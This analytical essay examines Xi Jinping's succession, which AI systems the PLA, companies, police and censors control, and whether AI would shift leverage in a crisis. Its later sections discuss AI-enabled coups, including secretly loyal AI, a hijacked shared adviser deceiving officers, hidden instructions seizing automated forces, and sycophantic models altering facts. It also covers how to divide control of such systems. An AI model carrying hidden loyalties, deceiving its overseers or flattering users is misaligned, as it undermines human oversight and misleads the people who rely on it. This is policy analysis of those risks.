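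The rumours may be informative even if they are false. Ajirotutu and colleagues note that the rumours' heroes are nearly always retired leaders from the years before Xi, which suggests nostalgia more than inside knowledge. People can also spread a rumour to find out who welcomes it. A wave of rumours might therefore be a sign of discontent among officials.

Xi's absence from public view is weak evidence of a crisis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a crisis starts in one month out of 240, and Xi always disappears for two weeks when it does. Suppose he also disappears for two weeks in one ordinary month out of 12, because of illness, holidays or private meetings. The chance of a crisis after a two-week absence is then only about 5%. The same reasoning applies to any sign that is common in normal times.

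### Which signs to watch

| Sign | What it could mean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Xi is out of sight for two weeks | Illness or removal | Low. It happened in September 2022 and he returned. |
| Xi travels less and sends Li Qiang abroad | Failing health or lost authority | Low. Czin thinks Xi trusts Li and, like many people in their seventies, travels less. |
| A key post in Beijing stays empty | A struggle over who controls the capital | Low. The Beijing Garrison went almost a year without a commander, and no coup followed. |
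| Xi's own appointees fall | A rival is attacking his network | Low. Xi has repeatedly removed people he promoted. |
| One of his oldest allies falls | Xi is in real danger | Moderate at best, after Zhang Youxia. |
| A civilian born in the 1960s or later sits on the Standing Committee and becomes a CMC vice chairman | Xi has chosen an heir | High, though he could change his mind. |
| State media stop calling Xi the core, or criticise his policies | He has lost control | High, but probably late. |
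| Party bodies or military commands announce different leaders | The leadership has split | Very high. |

In August 2025, Czin proposed that the fall of an old ally would be a better warning that Xi was in trouble than the loss of newer protégés. He counted Zhang Youxia in Xi's innermost circle at the time. By that test, Zhang's removal should have meant that Xi was in trouble, yet Xi came out of it with nobody of comparable standing left in the army. An old ally's fall is a useful sign only if outsiders can also tell who ordered it.

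Ajirotutu and colleagues consider propaganda one of Xi's strongest areas and probably the last place where a struggle would show. A sudden change of tone in the official media would be strong evidence of a struggle, but by then the decisive meeting might already be over.

After Xi's death, the first useful clue to his successor might be who heads the funeral committee. In the Soviet Union, the head of the committee became the next leader in 1982, 1984 and 1985. A better test of the army's position would be whether the theater commands and the armed police publicly pledged loyalty to the same person within a day or two. If several stayed silent after the others had spoken, their commanders might well be waiting to see who would win.

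## Which AI systems does the army control?

The army controls only some of the AI systems that could help a claimant win a contest over Xi's succession. A claimant would have to find his rivals, stay in touch with friendly commanders and reach the public before anyone else did, and AI could help with all three. The army runs its own drones and communications networks, and it has asked suppliers for thousands of mostly small AI projects. But private companies build China's best AI models, the police run the street cameras, and civilian offices run censorship.

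The army can own a system without controlling it. For example, if a brigade's drone depends on servers run by the private company that built it, the company can ground the drone. Only the brigade and its superiors can ground it if everything runs on the brigade's own computers, though they may still need the company for repairs.

### What the army has asked for

Most of the public evidence about the PLA's AI systems comes from purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. A request shows what a unit wanted, but not whether the unit received or used it. Many budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, so many of the projects were probably prototypes. The documents also leave out secret work, which may be more advanced.

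Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information for a commander and suggests what to do. Some units wanted programs that would read news, social media and business data and predict social unrest or political tension. One unit wanted software to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Such software might help an officer follow crowds in Beijing, but it would be much less useful in a quiet Politburo split, which would leave few traces online until somebody leaked it.

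Most of the targeting requests concern foreign wars. They cover tracking ships, recognising submarines by sound, calculating satellite orbits and picking out camouflaged soldiers. Hardly any of these capabilities would help a general choose between two rivals for the leadership.

Intelligence analysis may be further along. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. A separate Recorded Future summary, *Artificial Eyes*, describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on intercepted signals, satellite data and reports from human sources. The institute may never have built the model, since a patent application requires only a design.

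At least one military model, Tianji, is on the market. The Chinese company DataExa launched it in 2023 to plan missions, allocate forces and compile intelligence, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* in the newsletter chinatechnosphere. The newsletter also reports that Tianji has a user in the PLA. Customers can run the model on their own Huawei chips, so DataExa could not switch it off remotely unless it had built in a way to do so.

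Contract awards are better evidence than requests, because an award shows that the army has at least chosen a supplier. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* summarises a study of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, in which 1,560 organisations won at least one contract and 338 won more than one. The study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found that 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or defence research institutes. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private companies did better in the narrower market for tools based on DeepSeek's models, winning most of the contracts. So the army has many suppliers, and no single company could cripple its AI work by refusing to cooperate.

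### Drones and robots

The army already flies remotely piloted drones, but it is less clear which more autonomous machines it has in service. At the September 2025 parade in Beijing, it displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Any of these machines may have been a mock-up or one of only a few built.

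In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can support combat troops while driving itself at 50 km/h, according to a Reuters investigation carried in TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). The investigation also reports that the PLA has used armed robot dogs in drills. In November 2024 the PLA asked for packs of AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them (Taipei Times version, 2025).

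Swarms seem to be at a similar stage. Probasco and colleagues found a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. That would be impressive over the Taiwan Strait, but arresting rival leaders may not require such a large system. The 1976 arrests took place in one hall and one residence. Armed robots would matter more against a crowd that soldiers might refuse to shoot. The researchers do not name the Beijing Garrison or the Central Guard Unit as a buyer of any of these machines.

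### Networks and hackers

On 19 April 2024, Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined the army's space, cyber and information units. Three new forces under the CMC took over its work. The Information Support Force runs the army's communications and data networks, the Cyberspace Force conducts cyber operations, and the Aerospace Force handles satellites and other space operations.

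Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025) calls the Strategic Support Force a failed experiment. The force had absorbed several branches of the former General Staff Department, including the Third Department, which spied on foreign computer networks. Gertz, in The Washington Times, cites a US Air Force think tank's view that Xi wanted the services to fight together more effectively in places as far apart as Taiwan and the Indian Ocean. Both explanations could be right, and neither concerns the succession.

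Even so, the Information Support Force could matter a great deal in a succession crisis. Theater commanders depend on its networks for their orders, but it answers to the CMC, not them. If Xi died, its commander and political commissar might have to decide whose messages to carry. The force might also be able to cut off headquarters across the country. It could not stop a general from using an ordinary mobile phone, because state telecoms companies run the public networks. This power depends little on AI, since a technician with the right access could cut a line without it.

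The Cyberspace Force might try to break into a politician's phone or a police database, though no public source describes it doing so in a leadership struggle. There is little evidence about the military's use of AI for hacking. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 request from a military unit in Anhui province for a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacks. The unit wanted it to work with DeepSeek and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Practising on a closed network is much easier than breaking into a senior leader's well-defended phone.

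The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) added an annex on the Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, to its November report on Chinese models. The US government had restricted exports to Zhipu in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. A business link would not by itself give the company a say in what the force does, especially if the force keeps Zhipu's models on its own servers.

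### Watching its own people

The requests most relevant to a succession crisis are for surveillance. Army units asked for facial recognition that works on people wearing masks, and for cameras that can identify someone from the side. One base security project called for more than 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones. Another request was for storage for at least five million faces. That is more than twice the number of people in the PLA, so the system may cover visitors and civilians as well as soldiers, or the unit may have wanted spare capacity.

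Other requests concern phones and the internet. One unit wanted to recover deleted data and check people's WeChat and Alipay payments for gambling. Another wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and a third wanted to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues think the army may be watching its own soldiers for insider threats, but they can't rule out civilian targets.

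If such a system worked, the people running it could see which officers had suddenly begun calling or visiting each other after Xi's death. The cameras are ordinary commercial products, and many bases probably have them. It is much less clear whether the army has a working system that combines data on senior officers' movements, phone use and online activity. These officers would also know better than most people how to avoid being tracked.

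### Models on the army's own servers

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial companies, not the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models. The best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). The researchers found PLA requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, write documents and analyse flight paths, which is mostly office work.

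These requests are a tiny part of military purchasing. Over about six months in 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents that named DeepSeek, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

Once a company has published a model, the army can run it without the company's permission. DeepSeek and several of its rivals release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download the weights to a private server, and the developer can't see how that copy is used or take it back.

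The hardware to run such a model can fit in one room. Tianji's largest listed version has about 130 billion weights and needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, or 384 gigabytes in total. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 260 gigabytes, which leaves some working memory. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. Even compressed to one byte per weight, it would need at least 11 such chips, plus more for working memory. A headquarters could still house and guard a machine of that size.

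A downloaded model would therefore make the army almost independent of the model's maker during a crisis lasting a few days, but not over several years. The company could stop publishing its newest models, and the army would need engineers to adapt the old ones and chips to replace those that failed. Training a new frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, and most of the people who know how to train one work for the companies.

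The army also rents some computing. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster, equivalent to running about 1,140 processor cores for a year, and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips. A supplier could cut off rented computing immediately, but most of the chip requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for machines on the army's own premises.

Some of the army's AI also depends on American companies. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation. The companies can close the accounts used for this, but they cannot take back outputs that the researchers have already saved.

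### Could the army seize the rest?

Chinese law allows the state to requisition private property for defence, but generals cannot do this at will. Under the state constitution, the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, military units then submit their needs to local governments, which organise the requisition. If Xi had just died, a lawful seizure of computing centres would need the cooperation of the legislature's leaders, Han Zheng as the new president, and civilian officials in the cities concerned.

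The National Intelligence Law of 2017 offers a quicker route. It requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies, including military ones, requisition communications equipment and buildings. An officer could try to stretch this to cover a company's servers, although the law does not mention AI models and was not written for Party leadership contests.

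In a July 2024 resolution, the Central Committee promised to reform defence mobilisation and the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the army. The resolution gave no details or timetable, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

The Party normally hardly needs these laws, because few Chinese companies would refuse its leaders. But a company that received opposite instructions from two claimants would have to decide which to obey, just as a garrison commander would. The army would not automatically speak for the Party. Heath (2025) argues in *China's National Security* that a civilian-led National Security Commission now directs the response to most threats, with the CMC in a supporting role.

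Soldiers could ignore the law and occupy a company's offices. Moonshot and Zhipu are based in Beijing, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, more than 1,000 km away in the Eastern Theater Command's area. The companies' computing centres may be somewhere else. Soldiers could easily shut one down by cutting its power, but they would need the passwords and the staff to keep it working for them.

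### Police cameras and censors

The police camera network is probably the fastest way to find a politician's car in Beijing. The Ministry of Public Security and the local police run it, and unlike the armed police, they do not answer to the CMC. According to the Journal of Democracy, city governments are connecting their data systems across provinces, which helps the police.

One PLA unit asked for visitor terminals that could exchange information in real time with the ministry's mobile police networks. This connection would help guards check people at a gate, but it would not necessarily let them search the city's cameras, and the ministry could presumably cut it off.

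China's cameras and face recognition are mature, but the newer AI tools meant to interpret the footage are not. Police are trying out DeepSeek to analyse crowds, combine case files and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau write that most of these projects are still pilots, and that local police mainly use the model to draft documents and still rely heavily on manpower. Many areas also lack the computing power and energy to adopt such tools quickly, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Anyone using the system in a crisis would therefore need thousands of police to keep working.

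Civilians also control censorship and most propaganda. The Party's propaganda department directs the main media, the Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet, and online platforms employ their own moderators. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* argues that Chinese regulation has made the DeepSeek model very well suited to "public opinion guidance", the Party's term for bringing public views into line with its policies.

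The army has some means of persuasion of its own, including a newspaper. It has also requested systems that put one person's face on another's body in a video and generate a matching voice. One request was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another was for deepfake systems combined with loudspeakers and drones. If Xi were too ill to speak, a convincing fake video of him naming an heir would be very useful. But the public would see it only if a television station or a platform carried it, and viewers would have reason to doubt it if a rival said it was fake.

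### What the army writes about AI and command

Official military writing is clear that officers, not machines, should make the final decisions. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) examines more than 145,000 articles in the PLA Daily. Between 2018 and 2025, articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, while those explicitly giving the human commander the final say grew proportionally faster, from 45 to 153. The counts come from keyword searches and reflect the army's official position, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

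The newspaper's main argument, made in a 2025 article, is that only a commander can bear the risk and responsibility of fighting. A 2018 article describes the human as the "leading factor" in war. Software may sort information and suggest plans, and commanders may let weapons act within limits as long as they can still intervene.

The doctrine that machines must obey officers is separate from the older doctrine of the Party's absolute leadership over the army, which requires officers to obey the Party. At the founding of the Information Support Force, Xi told its members to obey the Party's command.

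The article also argues that Xi's distrust of his commanders' competence caused both the purges and the turn to AI. There is some support for this, since Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But Xi would probably have wanted military AI even if he had trusted all his generals. The PLA Daily's interest in AI was growing before the purges began in 2023, and other armies with no such purges are buying similar tools.

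### Why the systems may not work

Military researchers have made impressive claims for DeepSeek. According to one paper from the National University of Defense Technology, its design uses about 40% less energy in training than systems like GPT-4 and is just as accurate. According to another paper, it is one-eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Cheung and Lau also report that experts at an artillery academy find R1 too large for small drones and prefer the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions are the same size, so either the experts or Cheung and Lau's summary must be wrong.

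The same literature also reports serious problems with DeepSeek's models. They sometimes suggest overly aggressive targets, their response times vary, and their results are hard to reproduce when a network is under strain. The tests often use samples too small to support firm conclusions. Some researchers worry about leaks and tampering, and others about advice that nobody can explain. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss unusual behaviour in Chinese models. The committee is concerned about American users, but the PLA also has to test models that somebody else trained.

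The army is short of realistic data too. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and officers who fear being purged have reason to report good results. War on the Rocks cites Rob Pierce's prediction that the purges will lead to scripted exercises and inflated reports of readiness. A model trained on such reports would overestimate how ready units are. Succession crises provide almost no training data, because China has had only a handful since 1949 and the participants still disagree about what happened.

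Chips are a problem mainly for large projects. PLA units published hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Other requests specify Chinese products. A shortage would slow the training of large military models, but it would do little to stop a headquarters from running a published model.

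Corruption in the army's equipment department could affect all of this. An official who takes a bribe to accept a faulty missile can do the same for faulty software, which his successor may find harder to detect.

Officers may also ignore good advice. If a program estimated that claimant A had a 70% chance of winning, a garrison commander would still have to decide whether to believe it. He could not use the estimate as an excuse if A lost, since official doctrine makes him personally responsible. He would probably trust a phone call from an officer he knew more than the program.

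The ratings in the last column of this table are rough judgements for the first days of a crisis in Beijing.

| System | Who builds it | Who runs it and can switch it off | Present maturity | Relevance to a succession crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military networks | The army and its suppliers | Information Support Force | In use | High, though mostly not because of AI |
| Cyber tools | The army and its suppliers | Cyberspace Force and other units | Hacking in use; AI attack tools perhaps only in training | Medium: could expose phones or databases |
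| Drones and robots | State arms makers and private companies | The units that operate them | Remote control in use; swarms and autonomous vehicles mostly prototypes or displays | Low inside Zhongnanhai, higher against crowds |
| Decision support | State firms, institutes and private companies | Military headquarters | Mostly requests and prototypes | Low |
| Intelligence analysis | Defence institutes and private companies | Military intelligence units | Probably in early use | Low to medium |
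| Surveillance of bases and soldiers | Mostly commercial suppliers | Bases and military security offices | Cameras probably common; combined tracking unproven | High if it works |
| Downloaded AI models | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Whoever holds the server | Early use, mainly for office work | Low to medium |
| Newest models and large computing centres | AI and cloud companies | The same companies, under Party and state supervision | In use | Low at first, higher for governing afterwards |
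| Police cameras and data | Commercial suppliers | Ministry of Public Security and local police | Cameras in wide use; newer AI tools mostly pilots | High |
| Censorship and propaganda | Platforms and state media | Party propaganda offices, the internet regulator and platforms | In use | High |

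## Would AI give the army more leverage?

Much of the army's influence in past crises came from politicians' need for its soldiers. Deng Xiaoping could not clear Tiananmen Square without men willing to shoot, and Hua Guofeng could not arrest the Gang of Four without Wang Dongxing's guards. AI could strengthen the army by making each soldier more effective, or weaken it by letting a leader do without many of its soldiers and officers.

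### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could allow a few people, or even one, to take over a country. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can limit what a ruler does by refusing to cooperate. AI could remove this limit in three ways.

Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader. In one example, an army that feels threatened by a foreign rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots may carry out an illegal order.

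An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army while actually serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. That person could have the company's AI systems build the same loyalty into the next generation, and the army might eventually buy one of those systems without noticing the loyalty.

The last route is exclusive access. A few people would have far more capable AI than everyone else, and could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. This could work even if the army used no AI.

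The argument, published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed then. These systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers. AI has improved quickly since then, but most of the PLA's drones and robots are still either prototypes or remotely piloted.

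A coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other troops stayed out. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a confusing crisis. Chinese commanders might also stay out if they were unsure which claimant would win.

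The three researchers say their account of the risk also applies to autocracies, though most of their examples are about democracies. In the interview, Davidson briefly discusses China. He thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an "executive coup", in which a leader already in office removes the remaining limits on his power, because their leaders have already done at least half the work of removing them. In China, he adds, such a coup might only cement the existing system. In his account, the head of state is the one who gains power. Published work that applies the argument to the PLA's generals is hard to find, so extending it to them is an inference.

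### Fewer people to persuade

Suppose one claimant orders a rival's arrest, and the arrest requires the cooperation of ten people, including a garrison commander, his commissar and the officers who lead the detachments. If each has a 90% chance of complying and they decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI systems did the work of seven of them, only three people would have to comply, and the chance would rise to about 73%.

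This calculation assumes that a single refusal stops the operation. In 1989, Xu Qinxian refused, but the leadership replaced him and his unit went to Beijing anyway. Suppose A can make one replacement at each post where someone refuses, and each replacement also has a 90% chance of complying. A post then fails only if both people refuse, which happens 1% of the time.

| | Ten people needed | Three people needed |
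|---|---|---|
| A cannot replace anyone | 35% | 73% |
| A can replace each refuser once | 90% | 97% |

AI therefore helps a leader most when he cannot replace officers who refuse orders. Xi can dismiss almost any officer, so needing fewer of them would help him only slightly. A claimant whose authority is disputed would gain far more, because a rival could tell a dismissed commander to stay at his post, and there might be no time to find a replacement.

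The ten people may not decide independently. If they all watch the same announcement and all follow it or all ignore it, A's chance is about 90% whether he needs ten people or three, so AI would matter less than the announcement.

If AI reduces the number of people needed to carry out an order, the person giving it gains leverage, and so do the few people he still needs. They would probably include whoever keeps the machines and their networks running, so a garrison commander could lose influence to an engineer of much lower rank. AI could replace few people in an operation like the arrests of 1976, which took only a few dozen guards.

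Ordinary soldiers could lose the most leverage. In May 1989 commanders pulled their troops out of Beijing after residents had argued with the soldiers, but nobody could win over a robot that way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that security forces can restrain a government by overthrowing it, letting others overthrow it, or refusing particular orders. Automation weakens all of these restraints. The army could therefore become more powerful against crowds while its officers and soldiers lost power over the leader who commanded them.

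### A closer watch on officers

AI could also make plotting more dangerous. In the illustrative model of commanders, an officer's threshold for joining a plot is L/(W + L), which rises with L, the average penalty for failure. Suppose an officer in a failed plot loses 10 if investigators identify him, and they identify 40% of those involved. Then L is 4, and if W is 1, his threshold is 80%. If AI surveillance helps investigators identify 90%, L rises to 9 and his threshold to 90%.

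While Xi is alive, he gains from this at the generals' expense. The discipline inspectors gain too, because they would see the results first and could hide a friend's name or threaten to report an enemy. AI might let Xi rely on fewer inspectors, but he would still have to trust the ones he kept.

After the leader's death, the same surveillance system would make the army more likely to be a bystander. If better surveillance raises an officer's loss from backing the losing claimant from L = 4 to L = 9, he joins A only if he puts A's chance of winning above 90%, and joins B only if he puts A's chance below 10%. With L = 4, those limits were 80% and 20%, so officers now wait over a wider range of odds.

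If only A controls the surveillance system, however, an officer becomes less willing to join B but no more willing to join A. He now risks losing 9 if he joins B, but still risks 4 if he joins A. He therefore still joins A if he puts A's chance of winning above 80%, but joins B only if he puts that chance below 10%.

Software that looks for unusual contact between officers might be least useful in the days after Xi's death. Nearly every senior officer would have innocent reasons to call his colleagues then, so the software would raise far too many false alarms.

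The information going into the system may also be wrong, because officers who fear a purge send flattering reports upwards. According to War on the Rocks, disciplinary rules that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about the problem. Systems that rely on sensors are less affected by this problem. Phone and camera records could show where a general had been, but a judgement of his loyalty would still depend partly on what nervous colleagues wrote about him.

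### Whose orders count as genuine?

If a commander received an order bearing Xi's authorisation the day after Xi died, he would presumably ask who had sent it. A machine that checked only whether the authorisation was valid would carry out the order. Whoever held the means to issue orders in Xi's name could therefore exercise the chairman's authority over such machines for a while.

Little is publicly known about how the PLA confirms that an order comes from the chairman. But the War on the Rocks article suggests that the chairman responsibility system now channels operational authority through Xi and his personal staff. Those aides, along with the CMC's General Office and the Information Support Force, which runs the networks, would be best placed to pass on an order or hold it back. Their power would last only until a recognised chairman replaced them.

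The staff could instead cancel Xi's authorisation as soon as he died. The machines would then have no supreme commander until somebody registered a new one. If A and B both claimed the post, the officer in charge of the register would have to choose between them or leave the machines idle. So a fairly junior officer could become an arbiter, although either claimant could send soldiers to his office to force his decision.

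AI could also influence human officers by advising them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters take control of it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. But private advice, like a private phone call, can sway an officer only if he believes that his colleagues are receiving it too and trust it.

This scenario doesn't fit the PLA well at present, because the PLA buys from many suppliers and its doctrine makes commanders responsible for their own decisions. But many of its tools may run on the same few published models, so having many suppliers would offer less protection than it seems to.

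Control of a network is also valuable only if rivals can't break into it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examines the writings of Chinese experts, who doubted that the PLA could guarantee the security of its networks or maintain communications in a major war. They also worried about its weak testing standards.

The usual remedy is to divide control. Forethought recommends that different officers command different groups of machines, or that several people approve any large operation. It also recommends using machines from several suppliers and having an off switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. Xi already divides the troops around Beijing among several commands, so he has good reason to impose such rules on his generals, but he has much less reason to accept them for himself.

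Dividing control of the army's AI systems among several officials would not settle a disputed succession. If two of three officials had to approve an operation, one plotter could not launch it alone. But if two officials backed rival claimants and the third waited, nobody could use the systems. That might prevent bloodshed, but it would leave the guards around the leaders to decide who took power.

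### Forged and missing announcements

Once officers know that someone could forge a video of Xi naming an heir, they have reason to doubt genuine videos too. Suppose a commander will join a contender, A, only if he thinks A has at least an 80% chance of winning. He sees A on television claiming the Politburo's support, and thinks A has a 90% chance of winning if the broadcast is genuine and 20% if it is fake. If he is 95% sure that it is genuine, he puts A's overall chance at about 87% and joins. If he is only 75% sure, the figure falls to about 73% and he waits.

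Forgery might therefore do more to keep officers in barracks than to win them over. A claimant could overcome their doubts by meeting them in person. Davidson describes a method from Singh's book in which coup leaders gather the senior generals in a room, announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup, and watch whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each general takes the silence as a sign that the others agree. The more people distrust video, the more useful such a meeting becomes. It would favour someone with the standing to summon the generals, such as Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC.

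Suppressing a rival's message may be more useful than forging one. If B's supporters can't publish their version, officers are more likely to believe A's. This power belongs to civilian censors, not the army. AI could let them remove messages faster and with fewer staff, but someone would still have to tell them which claimant to silence. That is obvious while Xi is alive, but after his death the censors would have to choose a side, much as the commanders would. If they left an announcement online by mistake, it could show officers that the leadership had split.

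### Three levels of AI

The balance of power among generals, politicians and engineers depends on how capable the AI is. The table gives rough judgements, assuming Xi has named no heir.

| Level of AI | Who gains most while Xi is alive | Who gains most if he dies |
|---|---|---|
| Today's decision aids | Xi, slightly | Nobody by much; network staff a little |
| Large autonomous forces | Xi, if the machines take orders from Beijing; theater commanders, if they take orders locally | Whoever can issue valid orders, or the local commanders |
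| Systems better than human experts | Xi, if the Party controls the developers; otherwise the developers | The developers and the officials who supervise them |

Today's AI decision aids would do little to change the army's leverage. They might help a headquarters sort reports, but each claimant could probably find a similar program, and no program can predict what a frightened commander will do. Bad advice may be the larger danger. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the army's newspaper called AI models that alter facts to suit a user's biases a "severe threat". A claimant who asked such a model whether the theater commanders would support him might get the answer he wanted and order an arrest that failed without their support.

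Xi may also overestimate these systems. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) argues that intelligence officers avoid contradicting the accepted view, so Xi may not hear how well the army's AI works. Overconfidence in it might lead him to tolerate the gaps in his high command for too long.

Large autonomous forces would make a bigger difference, and the army is trying to build them. It calls its plan to base weapons systems on AI "intelligentization". *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) describes this as the focus of the army's recent reforms. On 30 July 2026, Xi told a Politburo study session that the army should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). Xi said the purpose was to increase fighting power, but the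 army could also use machines built for a war over Taiwan to patrol Beijing.

Xi would gain most if he could command the army's AI-controlled machines from Beijing. A general who wanted to resist him could not count on his own unit, because its machines would obey Xi. If theater commanders controlled the machines instead, each would have a force that did not depend on his soldiers' consent, and he might be able to act without his commissar. Xi would probably forbid local control in peacetime. But jamming could cut commanders off from Beijing in a war, so the army would have a strong military reason to allow it.

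Central control of automated forces would be safer for Xi but riskier for his successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that an enemy, a company or someone already in power could take over an automated military through political subversion, hidden instructions or hacking. If one post controlled all the machines, a dispute over that post would affect all of them at once. With local control, a claimant would have to win over the theater commanders one by one.

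Autonomous forces would still need people to repair, fuel and arm the machines and keep their communications working. Some of these people could stop an operation by staying at home, although the machines might keep running until their batteries ran out. A claimant who replaced seven officers with machines that needed four technicians would reduce the number of people he depended on only from ten to seven. If each had a 0.9 chance of complying, the chance that all seven would comply would be about 48%.

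Companies build China's best models, so civilian developers would be the first to build systems better than human experts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to his company's newest system and uses it to consolidate power. It also describes a less deliberate route, in which a government comes to depend on AI for critical operations.

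A Chinese executive would find the first route hard. He has no troops, and the police could arrest him before he turned his advantage into force. Davidson adds that an army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different equipment, so a company might struggle to make all of them secretly loyal. Someone could also discover the loyalty years later with a better test. A head of state, however, can demand loyalty openly and claim that it is legitimate. In a succession, the executive would probably be most valuable as one claimant's ally, particularly if the other claimant had no comparable ally.

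Chinese companies want to build such systems. The introduction to an English translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "Our destination is AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks. The introduction also reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That shortage may delay the most capable Chinese systems. It also lets the state choose which developers get ahead by deciding who receives the scarce chips. If the leadership put all the chips into one project, it would create the kind of centralised programme that Forethought considers most dangerous.

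Generals would have the weakest direct control over AI at this level. They could buy or seize a copy of a model, but the developers would probably have a newer one.

### Loyal to Xi, the chairman or the Party?

"Loyal AI" could mean at least three things in China, and they would lead to different results when Xi died.

If Xi died or became incapacitated, an AI system built to obey him personally might stop, continue with his last instructions, or obey someone who claimed to speak for him. People would be especially tempted to make that claim if he had suffered a stroke, because whoever controlled access to him would also control the only source of valid orders.

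An AI system designed to obey the chairman of the Central Military Commission would need a way to identify who held the post. That would work well after an orderly handover, when the old chairman's authority passed to the new one. It would fail when it mattered most, in a succession crisis where the post was vacant or two people claimed it.

Even an AI system loyal to the Party might have to decide important questions that the Party's rules leave open, such as who could call a Politburo meeting, whether a thinly attended plenum was valid, or whether the temporary chairman had been chosen properly. Davidson and his co-authors raise the same problem for constitutional crises in general and have no complete answer. If the system followed a designated committee, for example, whoever controlled the committee would control the system.

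The people who wrote the system's instructions might therefore decide the contest years in advance, perhaps without knowing it. Telling it to accept the first announcement on state television would favour whoever reached the station first, while telling it to wait for a full session of the Central Committee would give the guards and the garrison time to act. Davidson thinks people who work on procurement and software setup are better placed to change a military system's loyalties than officers who analyse the battlefield. In the PLA, the first group would include officials in the equipment system, which the purges hit hard because of corruption.

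The system might also not obey anyone. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng teach at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large-scale computer wargame. In a January 2025 article, they ask whether humans could still supervise AI that had surpassed them, and cite the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They conclude that AI must remain under human control. The article is evidence that people inside the PLA have thought about the problem, though its translator found no follow-up.

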